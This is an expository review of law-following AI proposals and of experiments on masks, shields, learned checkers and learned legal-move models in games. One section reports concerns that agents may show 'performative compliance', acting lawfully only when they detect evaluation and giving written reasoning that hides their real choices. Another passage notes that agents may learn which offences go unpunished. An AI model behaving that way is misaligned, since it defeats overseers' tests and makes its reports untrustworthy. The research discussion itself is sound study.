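The procedure thus blocks clear violations and weighs doubtful ones against their benefits. Suppose a storm has blown down the sign on a side street. The Counselor estimates a 20% chance that driving there is illegal, with a penalty of 50 points if it is, so the expected penalty is 10 points. Using the street would gain the delivery robot only 6 points, so it stays out. When the bridge closes and the gain rises to 16, it drives in. O'Keefe accepts such results because an agent that minimised every chance of illegality would be too cautious to be useful. But a large enough gain can still lead the agent to commit a probable violation, and its behaviour depends heavily on where the designer draws the line between "clearly"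 and "maybe" illegal.

The Counselor also depends on what the agent tells it. An agent that wants a favourable opinion has a reason to leave out awkward facts, including its own intentions. O'Keefe wants the Counselor to imagine an ideal trial in which everyone knows all the relevant facts, but he recognises that getting an AI system to disclose what it knows is an unsolved problem. The agent must also notice when it is unsure, and its training must not reward it for staying ignorant of the law. He offers no opinion on what training would produce such an agent.

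O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a proposal for AI agents with real responsibilities, especially in government. A law-following AI serves the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but obeys the law only when that is useful. A henchman often obeys the law because getting caught would cost its employer money. By this definition, an agent that has perfectly learned a penalty for detected violations is a henchman, because it complies only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the law.

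Their article gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than requiring agents to obey every law. It leaves open how much legal risk an agent may run. It assumes that language models can read statutes and cases directly, so nobody has to translate them into code. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests from 2023, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. By late 2025, according to Lawfare's proceedings, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points above the older GPT-3.5, and another OpenAI model, o3, had earned several A+ grades in law school exams. These results concern how well a model can determine what the law requires, and an agent that does this well may still break the law.

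### Training on the law's own texts

John Nay, who works in legal informatics (the study of law as data), proposes taking training signals from legal text. In a simple version, a model would be given the facts of a past case and trained to predict the court's ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Nay's argument that law, although it reflects who has held power, is the most democratic expression of a society's values available.

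Speakers at the Cambridge workshop noted that judicial opinions often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning behind a decision, and that briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors. Training on court records could also make a model over-restrictive. Hardly anyone goes to court over a plainly lawful delivery, so a model trained only on litigated cases would see few examples of ordinary permitted conduct, much like the predictor that had only ever seen "hand over the parcel" marked as forbidden.

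A model can also learn a signal that is illegal to use. The Lawfare proceedings describe a hypothetical agent that has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crime than women. It refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. No one instructed it to consider sex, and it may be refusing more of the dangerous requests as a result, but it could be breaking anti-discrimination law.

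### Who decides when the law is unclear

Many legal standards, such as "reasonable care", get their exact meaning only when a judge or jury applies them to a case, but an agent may have to act before then. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule.

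The prediction has to exclude some ways of winning cases. An agent might correctly predict that it would win after bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon, but none of these would make its conduct legal. US federal courts face a similar task when they must predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. It would be improper for them to consider that one of that court's judges is easily bribed. The ideal trial in O'Keefe's earlier post also excludes such wins. It sets the chance of detection, q, to 1 in the deterrence formula, so the agent gains nothing by acting unobserved.

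A checker cannot rely on predicting court rulings for rules that courts never consider. Many rules that bind the executive branch of the US government are unlikely ever to come before a judge, and these are among the rules that matter most for government agents. When courts do rule, one decision could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, which would put great pressure on whoever makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

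Predicting what people will decide is also different from predicting what experts think they should decide. When jurors judge whether someone was negligent in omitting a precaution, they give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most legal scholars favour the opposite weighting. Research discussed at the workshop found that language models share the jurors' tendency. If juries decide negligence cases, a checker that reasons like a juror may be more accurate, though a designer who wanted fewer accidents might prefer the scholars' test.

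Participants in Cambridge also asked whether a law-following agent should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose, but reached no consensus. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that both options cause problems. An agent that optimises for the wording will look for the nearest action that the wording doesn't prohibit. For example, if vehicles on Mill Lane must face north, the delivery robot can still travel south by reversing. An agent that follows the purpose must work out what the rule is for, which in her view brings back the disputes about values that following the law was meant to avoid.

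Her second point goes a little too far. A judge can establish what a legislature wanted to achieve without agreeing with it, and O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this when they say that agents will need to describe ethical views to understand the law. But people can still disagree about how to describe a purpose, and the agent's designer will have settled some of those disagreements in advance.

### Learned compliance or explicit rules

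The argument for learning is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Ashton observes that regulated activities involve far more rules than most research has considered, and that obeying one rule may mean breaking another, so a hand-written system also needs to rank them. The solid white line rule already has one exception, for a stationary vehicle, and a programmer who adds it will soon need to add others. A checker that judges whole cases can handle exceptions that nobody wrote down, and an agent trained on its verdicts might learn to do the same.

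Strict enforcement of written rules can also depart from what legislators intended. The Lawfare proceedings cite work on automated monitoring of websites under the EU's data protection law. Such monitoring could lead to strict enforcement of rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively. A checker that reports every technical breach would hold an agent to the rules just as strictly. An agent trained on the verdicts of a more tolerant authority might learn where that authority normally makes allowances, but it could equally learn which offences it can get away with.

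Explicit rules have the advantage that people can examine and change them. When a legislature amends a statute, a programmer can edit the corresponding line of code, whereas a policy trained on verdicts under the old law may need retraining. A person harmed by a decision can also ask which rule produced it. Researchers in law and computing have built argument graphs, diagrams that set out each step from facts to legal conclusion, for areas such as US trade secrets and the right to a fair trial in European human rights law. An opponent can challenge any step in such a graph, but a network's score for "forbidden" comes without reasons to dispute.

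Ashton makes a related objection to learning rules from demonstrations of good behaviour. This method may suit unwritten customs, but regulated activities have written rules. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and under its usual assumptions the method can miss rules that link events at different times.

The best of these arguments support different parts of the same system. A language model can learn to apply statutes without having their text trained into it. It can look up the current statute when a case arises, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect their agents to do, so an amendment takes effect without retraining. People can inspect the statute but not the model's interpretation of it, so they would still need a way to obtain reasons and appeal. An agent trained with a checker has no text to consult and is therefore the hardest to update when the law changes.

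### Lawful in tests and lawful in use

A regulator who wants proof of compliance before an agent goes into service will probably have to rely on tests. O'Keefe and colleagues favour requiring such proof in high-stakes settings, especially in government. Hernandez Delgado doubts that lawful behaviour in tests shows how an agent will behave in use. She warns that training may produce "performative compliance", where an agent acts lawfully when it appears to be under evaluation but may not when oversight weakens. She bases this concern on experiments in which language models recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour, or took harmful actions despite explicit prohibitions. An agent's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since it can omit the steps that actually determined the agent's choice.

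Her argument applies to law and values alike. Training may fail to make an agent care about a rule, even one that is perfectly drafted and democratically enacted. O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that present training techniques give no strong guarantee and often fail in the most advanced models. Their case for law over values rests on legitimacy and clarity, not on training being easier. The workshop's proceedings cite Hernandez Delgado on the legal status of AI agents but do not discuss her objection about tests.

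Testing the agent without the checker would not be enough to answer her, because the agent may recognise that it is in an experiment. She proposes a benchmark that looks for changes in lawful conduct between contexts, training that makes lawfulness part of how a model describes itself, and monitoring and restrictions after release. The benchmark has the same weakness if a model can recognise it. Monitoring after release is more secure, but it requires a checker for as long as the agent runs, and that checker would have to make all the judgments about causes and intent that training was supposed to make unnecessary.

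## Experiments that take the checker away after training

Testing without the checker carries little risk in games, because a mistake only wastes a turn or loses a match. In this section, "legal" means permitted by the rules of a game or by a safety specification that the experimenters wrote for the game, except in one experiment on compilers, where it means leaving a program's results unchanged.

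### What remains when the mask comes off

In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, the agent picks a square on the map at each step, and the unit standing there receives an order. The rule that the square must hold one of the agent's units is simple but easy to break. The agent usually has two units, a base and a worker, so only two of the 100 squares on the 10-by-10 map are valid choices. The agent earns a point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base.

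Agents trained with the mask scored 40 on this map, but only 25.93 when Huang and Ontañón tested them without it. In games of at most 200 steps, they picked a square with no valid unit about 129 times and one of the opponent's units about 8 times.

These agents broke the rule on most turns but still did far better than chance. If the games ran for the full 200 steps, the agents picked a valid unit on about 32% of turns, compared with 2% for random choice. On the 24-by-24 map, the figures were about 25% and 0.35%. Huang and Ontañón conclude that masked training leaves some useful behaviour behind, and these results support that. The reason may be that, although the gradient in masked training never directly lowers the score of a forbidden square, reward raises the score of the worker's square, so the worker's square often scores higher anyway.

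They also write that these agents performed significantly better than agents trained with penalties, which is true on the three larger maps but not on the 4-by-4 map. On the larger maps, no group of penalised agents averaged more than 1 point. On the 4-by-4 map, agents that lost 0.01 points for each invalid choice scored 40 and made almost no invalid choices, while agents trained with a mask scored 33.53 without it. A small penalty can teach both the rule and the task if the agent finds the reward often enough, as it apparently does with two squares in 16.

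The penalised agents that made no invalid choices on the larger maps could have avoided them by always selecting the base, which doesn't move, and ordering it to do nothing. The absence of invalid choices is therefore weak evidence that these agents had learned to identify which squares held their units.

The mask covered only which unit acts and which unit it attacks. It did not cover the direction of a move or a harvest, so a masked agent could still order its worker into a wall. The counts of invalid choices also leave out these directions. The test therefore shows how well agents followed one of the game's rules after losing help with it. They had learned the other rules by trial and error throughout.

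Naive masking, unlike ordinary masking, lowers the scores of forbidden squares after rewarded choices. Agents trained this way might therefore follow the rule better than ordinarily masked agents once the mask is removed, but Huang and Ontañón tested them only with the mask on. The agents scored 40 on the 10-by-10 map. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach that score, compared with 18% for ordinary masking.

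Zabounidis and colleagues report a much steeper fall in Craftax, the survival game with 43 actions. Their masked agents scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it. The game awards up to 226 points for achievements such as making tools and deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that achieves nothing and loses nine points of health scores −0.9. The scores of all three network designs they tested fell to −0.9. In a MiniHack task, where the agent must open doors to reach a staircase and the best score is 1, masked agents' scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

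It is unclear what these agents used in place of the true mask. The results table lists their scores under "predicted" masks, but they had no trained predictor, which an appendix gives as the reason for their collapse. They may have played with no mask, or with the output of an untrained predictor, which would block actions more or less at random. In the second case, the score would partly measure the damage from random blocking.

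Other measurements in the paper make a large fall plausible even with no mask. Early in training, the masked network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in places with no staircase, so without the mask it would waste many turns. The mask also blocked steps into lava, which the game allows and which kill the player, so the agent had no chance to learn to avoid them. Still, an invalid action in Craftax wastes only a turn, so it is surprising that the agent earned nothing in its remaining turns. Huang and Ontañón's test, where the agents clearly played without a mask, is better evidence of what a policy trained with a mask retains after the mask is removed.

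### Training the network to predict the mask

The remedy that Zabounidis and colleagues propose is a validity classifier, a set of extra outputs that estimate which actions the mask would allow. The network first turns the agent's observation into features, φ(s), which all of its outputs share. For each action a, a small layer h_a computes one number from those features. The sigmoid function σ then converts that number into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the action is valid:

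ν̂(s, a) = σ(h_a(φ(s))).

During training, a hand-written function that mirrors the game's code supplies the correct label for every action. For "descend", for example, it checks that the player is standing on a downward ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. The training program measures how far the estimates are from the labels and adds this error to the ordinary training objective:

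total loss = policy loss + 10 × classification loss.

The classifier and the policy share features, so reducing the classification loss also changes the features the policy uses. After masked training alone, the network's features for states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with its features for states where that action was invalid. Adding the classifier, with the better of the two losses described below, lowered the correlation to about 0.4.

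The form of the classification loss turned out to matter a great deal. At a typical moment in Craftax only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid, so a network that labels everything invalid is right 81% to 88% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues first tried focal loss, a standard method that gives little weight to easy predictions. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, each prediction contributes

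−(1 − p)² · log p.

The multiplier (1 − p)² is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.16 at p = 0.6, so training concentrates on the uncertain cases.

Focal loss treats all actions alike, although a mistake about an action that the policy would never choose does no harm. The second version therefore gives each action a weight that depends on how much a mistake would change the agent's behaviour. It compares two policies, π_true, which uses the true mask, and π_pred, which uses the predicted one:

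w_a = π(a | s) · |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the customer's door, and its policy gives "hand over the parcel" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1. The classifier wrongly marks handing over as invalid. To keep the logarithm finite, the program gives a masked action a score of −20 instead of minus infinity. If the score for waiting is 0, the predicted policy's log probability of handing over is about −20, and its weight is about 0.9 × 19.9, or 17.9. The weight for waiting is 0.23. After the program divides both weights by their total, the mistake about handing over gets about 99% of the weight.

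The same formula also applies to the opposite mistake, wrongly allowing a forbidden action. A masked policy can keep a high score for such an action, as it did for "descend". Allowing the action would then change the agent's behaviour a lot, so the weight is large.

At test time, the agent may take any action that the classifier rates above 0.5. The table gives average Craftax scores for the largest of the three networks.

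| Training | Score with the true mask | Score without the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, behaviour-weighted loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Without the true mask, the behaviour-weighted classifier scored 43.2, double the score of focal loss but no better than the 43.9 of agents trained with no mask. Those agents have the same score in both columns, which suggests that they played without a mask each time, although one sentence in the paper describes the 43.9 as a score with the true mask. The classifier had a small advantage with the simplest network, 28.6 against 26.9, but its results varied by more than that between training runs.

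Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss from working without the true mask, comparing 43.2 with 43.9. For someone deciding whether to remove the mask, the more useful comparison is between the same agent with and without it. That agent drops from 48.8 to 43.2 without the mask, a loss of 11%.

The score of 43.2 also comes from a policy combined with a filter. The agent no longer has the true mask, but a classifier trained to imitate it still blocks actions, and there is no score for the same policy without the classifier. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to imitate a mask well enough to replace it, but not whether the policy would follow the rules without one.

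Zabounidis and colleagues also trained one group of agents with the classifier but no mask, and the results suggest that a true mask may not be necessary during training. The classifier's predictions were 99% accurate, the same as in the group trained with both, and the two groups performed equally well with predicted masks. The true mask mainly made learning faster. In the MiniHack corridor, masked agents with the largest network reached a score of 1.0 after 63% of the training period, compared with 84% for unmasked agents.

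The unmasked group also provides evidence on whether a classifier can recognise a valid action before it has seen an example. Learning to predict validity did not prevent the group's probability of descending at a staircase from falling below 0.001 within 100 million frames of play. The probability recovered sharply at around 125 to 150 million frames, which Zabounidis and colleagues attribute to the agent having visited enough staircases by then.

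An accuracy of 99% also allows many errors. If it is an average over all 43 actions, the classifier misclassifies about two actions in every five steps. Most of these are actions the agent would not have chosen, which is why the weighted loss helps. Where a single violation is serious, though, the designer would need to know the error rate for the action that causes it.

Craftax and MiniHack generate their maps by algorithm, so these agents had to apply familiar rules to varied layouts. The experiments don't test rules that were left out of training, and the agents in them never gain by breaking a rule. The experiments also require correct labels throughout training, and Zabounidis and colleagues expect noisy labels to make the classifier worse.

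### Punishing an agent for blocked actions

An agent learns nothing about the moves a mask removes, so an obvious fix is to also subtract points for each blocked move. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first, or to cut off the other snake and make it crash.

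The shield does its calculations during the game, while the agent's snake moves down a corridor. It models where both snakes could be when the agent reaches the next crossing and for a number of steps afterwards. For each available turn, it computes the probability of a collision if the agent plays as safely as possible from then on. It blocks turns for which this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 1%. If every turn does, it leaves the safest one open.

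In a preliminary experiment with a simple learner, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one won 54. Könighofer and colleagues then trained four neural-network agents for 270,000 steps each. To find out what the agents had learned, they had each one play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The agents earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. Two of them also lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked in a state they reached, even if they had not tried that action.

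| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield (1% threshold) and penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield (50% threshold) and penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents are almost equally good. They never lose those games through a collision, only when the opponent finishes its apples first. The last column therefore roughly estimates how many games each agent failed to win because it could not avoid collisions by itself. This number was smallest for the agent trained without a shield, and penalties for blocked actions made up only part of the difference between that agent and those trained with one.

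Könighofer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. An unshielded agent loses 100 points at the moment it crashes, so it can easily connect the loss with the move just before it. The shield penalises a turn because it might lead to a crash several moves later. The corridor may look quite safe when the agent is penalised, and the agent never sees the crash it was penalised for risking.

This explanation fits the advantage of unshielded training better than it fits the results of the two penalised agents. A shield with a 50% threshold blocks only turns that are likely to end in a crash, so its penalties should be easier to learn from. It also lets the agent take more risks and so have more collisions. Yet the agent trained with this shield won fewer games once the shield was removed than the agent trained with the 1% threshold. The stricter shield blocks more turns and so issues more penalties,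 and the amount of feedback may have mattered more than its timing.

A lack of practice could also explain the result. A shielded snake rarely gets into positions that are hard to escape, so it gets little training in escaping them. Once the shield is gone, one poor turn can take the snake into positions it has hardly ever encountered. Penalties for the poor turn would make such positions rarer but wouldn't teach the snake how to escape them.

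The table gives one result for each training method and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs. Chance in the games could explain much of the gap between 776 and 741, but it could hardly explain the gap between 870 and 698. Unshielded training showed the same advantage in a second set of agents, which received no reward for cutting off the opponent and so kept their distance. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield needs to keep using it after training.

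### Withdrawing a shield gradually

That conclusion may apply only to shields that are removed all at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried phasing one out on six grid tasks where the agent cannot see everything that matters. In one task it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is, and in another it must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it.

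Carr and colleagues trained their agents for 5,000 episodes. Some runs kept the shield on throughout, and others never had one. Two more groups trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. One group then lost it all at once. In the other, the probability p that the shield applied fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent increasingly had to act without its protection.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
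|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The counts are averages across the six tasks. The figure of 27 is partly due to the shield, which still prevented violations while p was high. The 5 violations after training are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger. These agents also had very few bad experiences during training, far fewer than the group that lost its shield suddenly and ended up with 502 violations. So an agent may not need many violations to learn a prohibition, provided it already has a good policy and the violations happen while it is still learning.

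In Könighofer and colleagues' Snake experiments, agents that had trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one. In Carr and colleagues' grid tasks, agents that had trained with a shield did better, even when it was removed suddenly. One difference is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept training after losing the shield, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested a policy that had stopped learning. Another is that unshielded Snake agents learned to win most of their games, whereas unshielded beginners in the grid tasks seldom get far enough to learn anything useful. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps.

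When the shield is removed gradually, the agent ends up being trained by penalty. In the maze, for example, the agent loses 1,000 points for entering a trap, and this loss is what discourages it once the shield no longer applies. The shield brings the agent to a good policy before it has to learn from its own mistakes. If the reward included no penalty for breaking a rule, a designer would have no reason to expect the same result from this method.

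In one task, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever it might be stranded. In a variation with very short episodes, this leaves it too little time to reach its goal. Unshielded rovers took the risk, often arrived, and scored more on average than the shielded ones. If Carr and colleagues had phased out the shield under that time limit, the rover would have learned from the reward to break the rule.

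After the shield was removed, the agents still had some of the information it had relied on. A state estimator, built from the same partial model of the environment, still provided the positions they might be in. The agents could work without the shield, but it is less clear how they would have performed without the estimator.

### Learning from a checker that makes mistakes

In all these experiments the mask or shield was correct, or at least followed an accurate model, but a checker of real law would sometimes be wrong. Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, measured how wrong verdicts affect training, although they used an imperfect checker to save time.

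The agent rearranges a program's loops to make it run faster, for example by exchanging an inner and an outer loop. A rearrangement is legal if the program still computes the same results. When one step of a loop reads a number that an earlier step wrote, changing the order of the two steps can make the answer wrong. Checking these dependencies exactly took about 30% of the agent's training time.

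Tiwari and colleagues trained a neural network on 5.8 million labelled examples to predict the exact checker's verdicts. On test programs from the same generator, 92% of the rearrangements it classified as legal were legal, and it correctly identified 90% of the legal ones. These figures and the make-up of the test set imply that it also identified about 91% of the illegal ones.

They then trained three agents for 24 hours each. One received verdicts from the exact checker, one from the network, and one from a random procedure that labelled half of all rearrangements legal. Each agent lost reward for choices that its checker labelled illegal. On a standard collection of test programs, the programs produced by the agent trained with the network ran at 0.96 times the speed of those produced by the agent trained with the exact checker. Those produced by the agent trained with random verdicts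 ran at 0.62 times that speed.

The earlier condition for deterrence, (q − f)c > g, predicts this order. For the learned checker, q − f is about 0.91 − 0.10, or 0.81, so the effective penalty is about four-fifths of c. For random verdicts, q − f is zero, so the penalty has no deterrent effect.

The learned checker was faster, so its agent completed 1.18 million training steps in the 24 hours, compared with 0.64 million for the exact checker's agent. The extra steps partly masked the effect of the learned checker's errors, and with equal numbers of steps the gap might have been wider than 4%. The exact checker's agent did much better on four individual programs, while the learned checker's agent did better on two.

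Average reward during training did not reflect how accurate the checkers were. The agent with random verdicts earned about as much as the agent with exact ones, though its reward fluctuated more, and the agent with the learned checker earned the least. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the learned checker sometimes misclassified legal choices as illegal and penalised them, while random verdicts sometimes let profitable illegal choices through. Reward earned under a faulty checker is a poor measure of how well an agent follows the real rule, so measuring that requires testing the agent against a better checker.

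This test still used a checker. Tiwari and colleagues intend the exact check to stay on whenever the agent is in use, because a compiler must not change what a program computes. Errors in training therefore made programs slower rather than wrong. If the agent's choices were used without the check, the same errors could produce faulty programs.

The compiler's learned checker was trained on labels from an exact checker. But a designer with no checker might extract rules from an agent's past behaviour and use them to restrict its later training. Liu (2026) tried this on simple control tasks and reports in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that the extracted rules improved some training runs and harmed others. Liu abandoned the approach in favour of a program that records rules without influencing the agent.

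A mask made from an agent's own habits can make its own errors look correct. Suppose the delivery robot has usually turned north at a certain corner, and the program extracts the rule "at this corner, go north". As a mask, the rule blocks the other streets, so it looks better supported after every trip, although the traffic office never prohibited those streets. The robot's own records can't show that it is over-restricted. Requiring more confidence before accepting a rule doesn't easily fix this. When Liu set a high threshold, the resulting policies had no applicable rule in any situation.

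Extracted rules are also a poor guide to what an agent will do in new situations. Liu trained eight agents separately to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and described each agent's behaviour as a list of rules. On average, 56% of the distinct rules on two agents' lists appeared on both. In new situations, however, the agents chose the same push only 51.4% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

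## Programs that learn the legal moves of a game from play

Masks, penalties and labels all depend on a checker that can reject an action. A program can also learn from records of play in which every move is legal. These records contain no examples of forbidden moves, so the program has to infer the rules from which moves never appear. In this section, "legal" means allowed by the rules of a board game or, in one set of experiments, by the street map of Manhattan.

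### The rules that MuZero still receives

An early example is DeepMind's MuZero. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, chose moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. It used a simulator containing the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a neural network that learns to predict good moves and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

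MuZero still uses the rules at the root of the search, which is the actual position on the board. The environment supplies a list of legal moves there, and the search is limited to those moves. MuZero doesn't mask illegal moves in the simulated positions that follow. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it doesn't need to, because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games.

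The training target explains how it learns this. After each search, MuZero adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the share of the search that each move received. An illegal move at the root receives none, so its target is zero. Suppose there are four equally likely moves, the third is illegal, and the search divides its attention equally among the others. The changes to the scores are proportional to the target minus the prediction:

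0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08.

In ordinary masked training the third number was zero, whereas MuZero in effect uses the mask as a training label. Its search favours moves the network rates as probable, so it then spends little time on illegal ones. That matters because the network has never trained on what follows an illegal move, so its predictions there would be arbitrary.

The environment also supplies the new position after each real move, and the final result. MuZero therefore learns the rules from games that an external checker has kept legal. The comparison with AlphaZero measured playing strength with the list of legal moves available, so it is weak evidence of how MuZero would play without the list.

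### An Othello model that tracks the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) measured legality directly in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and represented each of the 60 playable squares with an arbitrary symbol.

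After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second model, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was only 0.02%. If a quarter of the test games began with C5, the rate in those games could have been as high as 0.08%. Some test positions may have been familiar, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the model had never received the sequences that began with C5. The test shows that the model could apply familiar rules in new games, but it doesn't test a held-out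 rule, because the remaining games still illustrate every rule of Othello.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network represents the board internally by training small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes on the same layer of an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activity to change the represented colour of one disc, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to predict the legal moves.

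The representation may be less complete than this suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained an Othello model further to output the whole board. It often recovered only "enough of" the board to calculate the next legal moves, and confused boards that allowed the same next moves. Two such boards can still allow different moves later in the game.

### Valid turns and forced detours

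A high rate of legal moves can also be easy to achieve. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

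The main experiment used taxi routes through Manhattan. The models received a starting point and a destination, then predicted the route one turn at a time. Some were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. In every case, almost 100% of the turns the models rated most likely were valid.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes did so for 10% of the locations tested, and the one trained on random walks for 50%. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

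They also forced the models off their chosen routes. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. They ran the same test on the two Othello models from Li and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of routes or games that remained valid. A valid taxi route must also end at its destination.

| Training data | No forced moves | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced |
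|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 |

The models trained on purposeful behaviour failed almost at once, although every move forced on them was legal. A record of good play contains few bad but legal moves, so a model can reproduce it without learning the limits of legality. Random play covers those limits much better. In the Othello comparison, the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

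Chess models show a similar weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks that try to steer a model into an illegal move. A model trained on a large collection of games from the website Lichess seemed fairly robust until the researchers began the games with 10 to 30 random but legal moves by each player. The attacks then succeeded significantly more often, and the researchers concluded that the model had not captured the true rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports better results. Its model reliably played legal moves in highly unfamiliar positions and coped with variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, though its strategy adapted less well. Both results can be right, because an attack searches for the rare position where a model fails. The attack results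 are more relevant to someone who needs a rule never to be broken.

### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi models by the routes they produced. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal signals and reached a different conclusion about its errors. The model has a distinct signal for almost every intersection, and from 99.4% of these signals they could recover exactly which turns were legal at that intersection. They also replaced the signal for the taxi's current position with one for another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, this usually made the model choose the correct turn for the new position.

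The model mostly goes wrong by losing track of where the taxi is. Its thousands of intersection signals overlap, and on unusual journeys the signal for the true position weakens, so the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. Rides typically start 9 moves from the destination in training, but the rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away, and 8.5% of them included an illegal turn. When 75% of turns were forced, 25.6% of rides included one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of the long rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

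Many position errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its position afterwards. It may therefore be partly useful that the Othello model confuses boards with the same legal moves.

This corrects the earlier account only for models trained on random walks. The model trained on shortest routes does seem to lack a usable map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in it, and could recover the exact set of legal turns for only 18.1%.

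The two models make different kinds of mistakes. The random-walk model has the rules roughly right but applies them to the wrong place, while the other model's mistakes are mostly about the rules themselves. More feedback on what is legal at each intersection would help the random-walk model little, but practice on long and unusual journeys might help it a lot. An experimenter can't tell which kind of training an agent needs just by counting violations.

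### Rewarding chess models for legal moves

None of these sequence models received feedback on whether its own moves were legal. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) added such feedback to models that had already learned chess from transcripts. They made ten copies of a small language model trained on chess games, then trained each copy further on the games of one grandmaster. These "experts" write their moves character by character in standard chess notation.

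The experts then played Stockfish, a strong chess program, at its weakest setting. A single illegal move lost the game. Depending on the expert, the model made no illegal moves in about 78% to 87% of games. This is consistent with a very low error rate per move, because a model that makes 45 moves a game, each with a 99.5% chance of being legal, finishes only about 80% of its games without an illegal move.

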